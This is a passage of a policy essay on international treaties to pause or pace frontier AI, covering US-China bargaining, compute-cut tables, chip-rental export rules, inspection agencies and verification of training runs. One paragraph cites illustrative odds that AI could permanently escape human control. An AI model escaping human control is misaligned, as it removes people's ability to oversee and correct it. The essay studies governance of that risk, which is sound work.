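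Chinese responses to Anthropic's proposals have focused on this point and on the company's motives. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had called for developers to slow down or pause only days after it reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Another Fudan commentary said that Amodei's policy proposals centred on a coalition of the United States and its allies that would tighten chip controls and secure democratic leadership in AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that, after the September essay, the state-run newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

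The suspicion about the listing is hard to test, since observers in Shanghai couldn't tell a sincere warning from a convenient one. The complaint about the coalition is fairer, because Amodei does propose both to negotiate with China and to keep it behind. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Lorenzo Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci thinks the two sides could more easily agree on what everyone stands to lose.

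The Cold War precedent that appeals to Americans may put Chinese officials off. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) recounts a conversation between an American columnist and a counterpart in Beijing. The columnist said that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One conversation is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but it suggests that a proposal meant for Beijing may be better off not being named after the SALT arms talks.

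Noah Smith draws the opposite lesson about leverage in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments as low. If Smith is right, widening the lead improves the chances of a treaty, whereas if Goldstein and Salib are right, it does so only when the United States offers to trade some of the lead away. So far, Xi Jinping has spoken in favour of AI safety without offering a limit on training, which is consistent with either view.

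Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, have modelled the choice between pausing and racing as a game between two countries. According to The New Indian Express, each country's decision depends on how far apart the two are, how much the winner gains, how harmful it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In some cases both pause, and in others both race or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. There are also cases where both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.

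The newspaper's columnist, Aditya Sinha, thinks Amodei's plan assumes the last of these situations. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that belief. This is a useful warning about relying on pressure, although a model with so few inputs cannot show what China would do if offered chips in exchange for restraint. Sinha also points out that American leaders are emphasizing the rewards of winning. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies the largest possible advantage for the winner, and no factor in the model reduces the room for agreement more.

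### Could the United States slow down alone?

If Chinese developers advance largely by learning from American ones, the United States might be able to slow AI development in both countries without China's agreement. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who fear losing the race by slowing down misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The AI Futures Project agrees that slowing American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal.

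One of the two approaches ChinaTalk examines is for American companies to hold finished models back longer while they test them. An extra six-month delay would also deprive Chinese companies of about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. The delay would give defenders more time before a dangerous capability became public, but it would not slow research inside the companies, where an uncontrolled model might first cause trouble.

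The other way is to restrict what developers use for research, such as compute. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. A company that gives up half its compute therefore loses much less than half its progress. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself put American developers about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers half of that for China. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. The table applies that rate to larger cuts in American research compute, assuming that Chinese compute stays the same and that distillation always recovers half the lead.

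| Share of compute American developers keep | Advantage over Chinese developers | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | about 10 months | about 5 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | about 3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | about 2 months | about 1 month |

These figures describe where the lead would eventually settle, not how fast it would shrink. The assumption about distillation may also be too favorable to the United States. If distillation were always worth 6.5 months, American developers would lose their lead when they cut their compute to a quarter. That seems unlikely, because a follower has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead. Moderate cuts therefore look tolerable, but very large ones would leave the United States barely ahead.

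Some of the AI Futures Project's proposals for American law would sharply reduce AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would require them to use 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving their models. Another option would let companies use AI in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The last would cap each company's estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps at 1% a month.

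The AI Futures Project explains that last figure with an example of how much risk American action alone might remove. In the example, AI developing at full speed has a 75% chance of permanently escaping human control. American regulation that still keeps the country ahead of China lowers the chance to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative guesses from people who consider the danger unusually high, but they show why the group recommends domestic pacing, though not as a substitute for a treaty.

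Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. In Lifland's view, the United States should therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate Plan A or the MIRI design. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without losing and use other means to slow China down.

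Leicht would object that pausing and then restarting from a worse position is a blunder. Lifland's sequence carries that risk, since each month of an American pause would shrink the lead that gives China a reason to bargain. Cutting research compute is a safer first step than stopping completely, because it also signals restraint and the United States could keep it up for longer.

Whether any of this works depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American companies. mtslive suggests measuring what share of each new foreign model's abilities comes from public American models. Negotiators could also use this measurement to work out how long the United States could safely wait for an answer from Beijing.

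### How an agreement would end

Each side would also want to know what happens if the deal fails. A two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, but if other countries have joined, one withdrawal may leave the rest bound by limits that no longer protect them.

A frontier AI agreement could become pointless even if no member left or cheated, because a country outside it might pass the limit or new algorithms might make a compute threshold meaningless. It could also end because it had worked. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree on which methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They leave the details open, so the country that was behind and the country that was ahead might later disagree about whether the same safety evidence meets these conditions.

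The four-month notice period discussed earlier is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. A shorter period would let a newcomer start training before the others were free to respond, while a much longer one would make countries more reluctant to join.

That calculation does not cover the two countries that matter most, because they already have large data centres. At the rate used earlier, a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in just over eight days. The notice period would protect the other side only if inspectors could monitor those chips until it ended. The period would also need to get longer or shorter as construction times did.

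Nuclear treaties have used notice periods of similar length, with three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and six in the American-Soviet treaty on missile defences. In 1993, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended it one day before it took effect. When it resumed the withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A frontier AI treaty could prevent this by restarting the full notice period whenever a party suspends its withdrawal.

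## Which other countries would have to take part?

A short slowdown by the United States and China would need help from the countries that make advanced chips and from those where developers rent large data centres. An agreement meant to last for decades would need almost every country that could buy enough chips. The table sorts countries by how they could affect an agreement, and some fit more than one row.

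| What a country could do | Examples | What an agreement would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Make advanced chips or the tools to make them | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Refusing to supply anyone who breaks the limits |
| Host large data centres for foreign developers | Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Norway | Reporting large clusters and admitting inspectors |
| Fund a frontier project | European countries, Canada and others acting together; perhaps the Gulf states | Accepting the same training limits as the leaders |
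| Only bear the consequences | Most other countries | Little on training, but their support would make the rules more legitimate |

The countries that supply chips have the most power over an agreement and are probably the easiest to recruit. Belfield notes that American export controls already depend on their cooperation. Taiwan is harder to include because China claims it as its own territory and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. But Taiwan could take part without signing as a state. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a member.

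### Rented chips and the countries that host them

Chinese companies that rented American chips abroad helped turn Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The US Commerce Department restricted these rentals on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence in any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement can apply to chips installed years ago if the operator starts using them for such a customer. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run among them.

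The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the limit at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the rate used earlier, 750 chips perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in five months, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take them more than 50 years. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to train a modest model, but not one close to the frontier.

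Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 came closest to the American frontier this year, is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, its usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or more if it lost all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. The estimate comes from an anonymous person familiar with the company and assumes a complete cut-off, which may not happen. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

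Some other Chinese developers depend less on foreign hosts. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, says Alibaba and Moonshot are among the heavier users of overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. Z.ai's next flagship model is also late, but Reuters' sources attribute that partly to American defences against distillation, so the delay is weaker evidence of dependence on foreign hosts.

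A developer near the frontier may lose half a year because of events in data centres outside China and the United States. In response, Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and searched harder for compute in Europe. If a treaty covered only some of the countries that host data centres, developers would move to the others.

The countries hosting the data centres have a lot of money at stake. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to Latiff and Kok, in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. The United States did not ask for the hosts' consent, because it could act through its control of the chips. The Commerce Department also said it might impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips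 Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply. Singapore's prime minister said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials carry out checks, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

This kind of pressure has limits. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had asked Congress for a law to change this. A court might therefore find that the department has exceeded its powers. Chinese companies can also still lease data centres inside the United States, according to analysts cited in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*.

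A treaty would also have to treat American and Chinese companies more equally than the American rule does. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but American companies are exempt if they report what they send. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless everyone involved has prior approval. China would be unlikely to accept a limit on training if host countries monitored only Chinese customers. Malaysia, for example, would have to report an American company's cluster on the same terms as a Chinese one, which American officials have not asked it to do.

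### Belfield's inspection agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes letting other countries buy the best chips if they accept the rules. His International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, check compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. It would monitor individual companies and computing sites, whereas a rival proposal, the International AI Organisation, would certify whole countries, much as the UN's civil aviation body does.

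The agency would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would test models and agree on how to test them, and governments would turn those methods into common standards at AI summits. Monitoring would come next, followed by trial inspections of data centres. The IAEA also developed gradually. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding in 1957, and frontier AI would change greatly in that much time.

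The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join, because its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield borrows the idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards.

The members would first give every such chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. If a chip went missing, its last recorded owner would be responsible. Random audits would check the records, and chips made later might contain hardware that confirms their location. A country that broke the rules could keep the chips it had, but Belfield expects them to be out of date within a few years.

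He particularly wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. But large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent having to earn access, and others might see the agreement as a permanent division between countries that are allowed to have the technology and those that are not.

The US government wrote a version of this trade into its regulations. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave most countries a fixed allocation of chips, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Governments that made satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as many. The Biden administration published the rule in its last week, the Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Nobody therefore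 knows how many governments would have accepted the offer, and other governments have now seen the United States withdraw it.

China is the larger problem. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, because the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage and China objects to the chip controls. About four of the nine developers at or near the frontier would then be outside the agency. Under his chip agreement, however, China could regain access to chips by accepting inspections.

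### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for the inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips. Both inputs are scarce and take large, expensive facilities to produce. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have objected that AI is only software. Belfield replies that the equipment used for training is physical and can be inspected.

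That reply does not help once training is over, because a thief can copy a model's weights but not plutonium. The compute needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors can learn a good deal about a country's intentions from how highly it enriches its uranium, whereas the same AI chips can switch from recommending videos to training a frontier model within a day.

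The NPT also puts the main burden of inspection on the countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. A treaty limiting frontier AI would instead have to begin with the countries that are furthest ahead. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry through a treaty. This may be too firm, since the two governments have discussed exchanging test methods, although they could do that without letting inspectors into laboratories.

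### Could middle powers build frontier AI together?

Countries other than the United States and China might prefer to build their own systems. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay published by OECD.AI that gives its writers' views rather than the OECD's, argues that they could do so by pooling resources. In October 2025, American firms held nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, while China held 15% and Europe 5%. But by the essay's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

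The economic case is that partners can share the large fixed cost of training a model, and each country can then run the model for itself. The essay's precedents are the European physics laboratory CERN and the planemaker Airbus, which showed that European countries could together challenge American dominance in aircraft.

The project would have enough hardware to be a serious follower of the American companies. At the rate used earlier, Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips, would need about 20 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. According to the essay, five European "gigafactories" should each have more than 100,000 chips by 2027, and together they could finish the same run in about a month. But if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run in mid-2027 would take the five sites about two years. Newer chips would shorten that considerably,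 but the American companies will have them too.

Talent is a less certain advantage than the essay suggests, because its count includes researchers born in Europe or Canada who now work for American companies, and the project would have to persuade them to leave. Money is also short. The EU has committed about €20 billion to AI computing, while American technology companies announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in 2025. A joint project could probably build a good model for government use, where trustworthiness may matter more than the highest score, but it is unlikely to reach the frontier while the leaders are moving at full speed.

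If a treaty made the United States and China freeze their largest training runs, the middle powers would have a fixed target to catch up to, and better algorithms would bring it closer each year. A third frontier project would therefore become more attractive and more likely to succeed. The United States could try to stop such a project by withholding Nvidia's chips, but the Dutch government has some leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines.

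The project would also be harder to inspect if each training run were spread over several smaller sites. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on methods that would allow this, by letting separate national centres train one model while each keeps its own data. This would suit governments that don't want to send sensitive data abroad.

Bringing the middle powers into the agreement before they build anything would be safer. One way to do this is Belfield's joint project between the United States and its allies. He ranks it above purely private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He compares it to the F-35 fighter, whose costs were shared among allies and which became notorious for delays and overspending.

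### A coalition of democracies

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes starting with countries that already trust each other. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other against hostile uses of AI and refuse to use it for repression. Less closely aligned countries could join later if they met the standards. The benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion would grow over time, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

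In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models but objects to a closed group. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country, member or not. Members could verify only what happened inside the coalition, while some of the greatest dangers might be outside it. Other countries would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing, especially poorer countries, which may suffer most because their hospitals and cyber defences are weak.

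Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, with the most exposed countries helping to set standards for testing and reporting. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Ryan concedes that broad talks can fail, as they did in 2001, when the United States walked away from a decade of work on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early.

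The verification argument damages Amodei's plan more than the legitimacy argument does. A coalition without China could usefully coordinate safety rules for American companies and their customers, but it couldn't confirm that Chinese developers had slowed down, so its members would have little reason to slow down much themselves. On legitimacy, Ryan may expect too much of the UN, given its slow talks on autonomous weapons. Many governments also seem to care more about getting the technology than about writing the rules. Chatham House finds that both developing countries and middle powers put access to AI ahead of regulation, and that Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, appeals to shared interests instead of democratic values. If so, Amodei's offer of chips would attract members more easily than his conditions about repression would.

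### A small club or a wide membership

The economist Scott Barrett studied the same choice in environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Since no world government can make countries join or obey, a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to stay. In both of his mathematical models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

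Suppose, for example, that a country loses 10 units by exercising restraint, and that its restraint gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. One country acting alone loses 6, and two acting together lose 2 each. Three countries gain 2 each, since each receives 12 and gives up 10. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then abandon restraint too and the gain would disappear. But a fourth country already receives 12 without restraining itself, and would get only 6 (16 minus 10) if it joined. The agreement therefore stays at three members, whether the world has four countries or 190.

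Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* contains a result that favours a two-country deal. Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate against cheating. The threat is weaker when they can renegotiate, because after someone cheats they may all prefer a new bargain to a punishment that hurts them too. Two countries can still sustain full cooperation under these conditions, but three or more may not be able to. A successful middle-power project would therefore make cooperation harder to sustain by adding another player.

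Unlike the fourth country in the example, most countries have no frontier developer, so they would give up almost nothing by accepting a limit on training. They could still undermine the limit by hosting developers who want to avoid it. Barrett uses the term *leakage* for the equivalent problem in environmental treaties, where production moves to countries outside the agreement.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because production would have moved to those countries without the ban, so members had their own reason to enforce it. He also argues that a treaty that can punish countries for staying out can, with little extra effort, deter its members from cheating. Refusing to sell chips to compute havens would follow the same logic. The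 United States has already accepted lost sales to keep chips from China, though it might hesitate to punish a close ally.

For some problems, Barrett prefers "broad but shallow" treaties to "narrow but deep" ones. He gives the example of climate change, because cutting emissions becomes cheaper overall when more countries take part. Limits on frontier training are different because they would fall almost entirely on a handful of countries. The United States and China could accept strict limits, and any country that started a frontier project would have to accept them too. A much wider group could take on lighter duties, such as reporting large clusters, tracking chips and refusing to host unapproved training runs.

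The NPT was negotiated in a similar order. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and other governments negotiated changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons won promises of help with civilian nuclear power and of talks on disarmament. The Montreal Protocol likewise paid developing countries' compliance costs. Barrett considers such payments necessary for threats against outsiders to be fair.

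The obvious incentive for countries to join a frontier AI treaty is access to the models. Access through a developer's servers would work better than a copy of the weights, because the developer could cut it off if a country broke the rules.

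## Could cheating be detected in time?

Penalties, such as cutting off a country's access to AI models, only help if somebody notices the violation in time to respond. *Verification* means checking whether another party to an agreement is keeping it. Inspectors with enough access could already count the chips in declared data centres, but most of the technology for confirming what those chips compute needs years of development. Research is harder to monitor than chips. Even good checks may become too slow as a pause goes on, because a country that cheats late can catch up faster than one that cheats early. In one mathematical model of a two-country pause, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, although that figure depends on inputs that nobody has measured.

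### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides the task into four questions. Suppose a country declares a data centre and reports that it is used only to run an existing model for customers. Inspectors would need to know whether the chips really did that work, whether the agreement allows it, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether the country has other large groups of chips that it has not declared. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so the whole system is about as reliable as their answer to that question.

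Their proposals cover only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. At the rate used earlier, 5,000 chips running for three months perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is four times the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 and a thirtieth of Grok 4's. Checks at this scale would therefore suit a limit near the frontier, but they would not be enough for the MIRI draft, because the same 5,000 chips would reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

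Having few large sites helps with all four questions. A frontier training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so inspectors can focus mostly on the sites that hold that many. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of facilities. Each facility would need its own cameras, guards and inspectors. Companies and universities could still own the chips and use them remotely.

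### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves and track it until the owner scraps it. Existing chips are harder to track because there are millions of them and no central register.

The simplest form of verification needs no new technology. Each country reports where its chips are, inspectors visit and count a random sample, and cameras monitor whether the chips stay there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits.

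Chips could also report their location by timing signals between themselves and servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart thought in late 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away. A separate secure processor, fitted beside existing chips, might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

Searching from outside works better for larger sites. Scher and Thiergart think it may be effective if the sites that matter hold more than 50,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a figure of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but this comes from a single analysis, which acknowledges that deliberate concealment needs more study. A site with 10,000 chips would need four years to repeat Grok 4's training, but only a month to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Detection from outside could therefore be much more useful for enforcing a ban on record-breaking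 training runs than for enforcing a low compute limit.

### Six ways to check what chips do

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. In principle, any one layer would be enough to answer all four questions, so a treaty that used several would have backups. The table gives their July 2025 assessment, updated where later work has changed it.

| Check | What it could establish | Readiness | Main limit |
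|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data a chip ran | Parts exist, but probably not secure enough against a hostile state | Engineers can rarely fix hardware flaws after manufacture |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Small pilots in 2026 | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
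| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running samples of the work | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Small pilots of re-running in 2026; the sensor methods are still in research | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready | Depends on who knows and whether they come forward |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Ready | Some people lie well |
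| National intelligence | Violations anywhere, even without the other side's cooperation | In use | Other countries have trouble checking the evidence |

The easiest technical method to picture is re-running parts of the training. The operator hands over the training code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether they get roughly the same result. Power meters help them judge whether the chips also did work that wasn't declared.

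Small measurement errors can matter at large sites. If inspectors could account for the computing power at Amazon's Indiana campus to within 5%, they could still miss about 23,500 of its 470,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in 12 days. That error would not matter under a treaty that limited only training runs larger than Grok 4's.

Checks built into the chips would be more exact, but each country would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel figures showing that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. If existing chips proved too insecure, their owners might have to replace them, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate recording devices avoid that expense, but a treaty might need millions of them.

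The three methods that rely on people are ready to use because governments have used them for decades. They work partly because so many people help build a frontier model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a company is doing, so these methods will probably become less effective.

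The technical work started late and on a small budget. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for one of the leading hardware approaches and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related research in 2025.

Some of the research has since produced working equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot in which the company records network traffic and re-runs computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it and publish the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips when neither side trusts the other's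 processors, but the method does not address undeclared chips. These projects are useful, but the equipment has been fitted to only a few racks, far short of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Scher and Thiergart still think countries could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can walk through the building, read the logs and question the staff does not need a tamper-proof chip. A treaty signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on much more intrusive inspections than one signed later.

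### Why research is harder to monitor

The MIRI draft would ban some AI research and limit chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check whether such a research ban was working.

Cheating would be hard to detect mainly because a lot of useful research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, and the MIRI draft would let anybody keep 16.

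Small experiments do not always lead to better frontier models, however. Developers report that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret research group would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Eight target secret projects, 12 apply to companies that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Many have precedents in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The US nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention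 lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so, which suggests that governments may be reluctant to use even the powers they have.

Scher favours automated review of declared companies, in which an AI system reads a company's code and alerts a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious. Reviewing the methods used in every large training run may be the most promising measure. This would make it difficult to use the results of secret research on the largest computers, which inspectors would already be watching, though it would not uncover the research itself.

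A ban would also discourage people who were never likely to be caught. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would mean it took almost 60 years, instead of almost six, before a training run at the MIRI limit could match Grok 4. Progress would probably slow by less, because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas first, and a single breakthrough could undo years of delay.

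Automated AI research could make most of these measures much less useful. At present a secret project needs both chips and experts, and governments can keep track of the experts. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project will need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, and automated research would make finding them even more important. Some measures could also do harm, since a government that can monitor researchers could use that power against its political opponents.

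### When openness threatens security

More access makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also reveal information unrelated to the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons. States refuse unlimited inspections because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, since unlimited inspections would remove that fear.

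In their model, inspections must reveal enough that cheating is not worthwhile, which sets a minimum level of openness. But they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even when both sides would gain from one.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow its government. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections that Britain did not want. Most American and Soviet agreements during the Cold War covered weapons that each side could monitor without the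 other's help.

The conflict between openness and security is mild when an activity takes place at a few large civilian sites, and severe when the activity is small, quick and similar to ordinary work. AI data centres are large, few and mostly owned by companies, which eases the conflict. But the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work, and they hold the weights and methods that developers most want to keep secret, which makes it worse. Counting chips should therefore be much easier to accept than inspecting a laboratory's code. If governments took over frontier development, even counting might become harder to agree on, because the sites would then hold military secrets too.

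Technology might reduce the conflict. Baker and colleagues describe sealed computers that would test a model for compliance and give inspectors little more than a yes or no. If these worked, a country could prove it was keeping the agreement without handing over its weights. But they depend on the least mature methods in the table, so the conflict would be most severe under an early treaty.

Domestic politics may also affect what rivals accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty, such as that caused by a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that expect to be deceived may then risk intensive verification, while those that already had informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring. The United States and China have so far relied on informal understandings about AI, but a limit on training would need intensive verification.

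### How long would the other side have?

A *breakout* is a secret advance by a party that has agreed to hold back. The *response window* is the time the other party has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan calculates how this window changes when a leading country and a follower both pause their AI development but keep installing chips.

The calculation starts with a follower that is six months behind and breaks the agreement while the leader stays paused. In a simplified version, the follower advances at a speed of

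a + δG

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader's existing work. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, so the follower slows down. The time it needs to catch up is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. If δ is about 13% a month, and learning from the leader at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, T is 12 months. At its original speed, the follower would have closed the gap in six. Gan did not discover the 12 months, however. He took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and fitted the equations to them.

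The fuller version adds growth in compute. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research capacity doubles every year. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that cheats after two years starts with four times the research capacity, so it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

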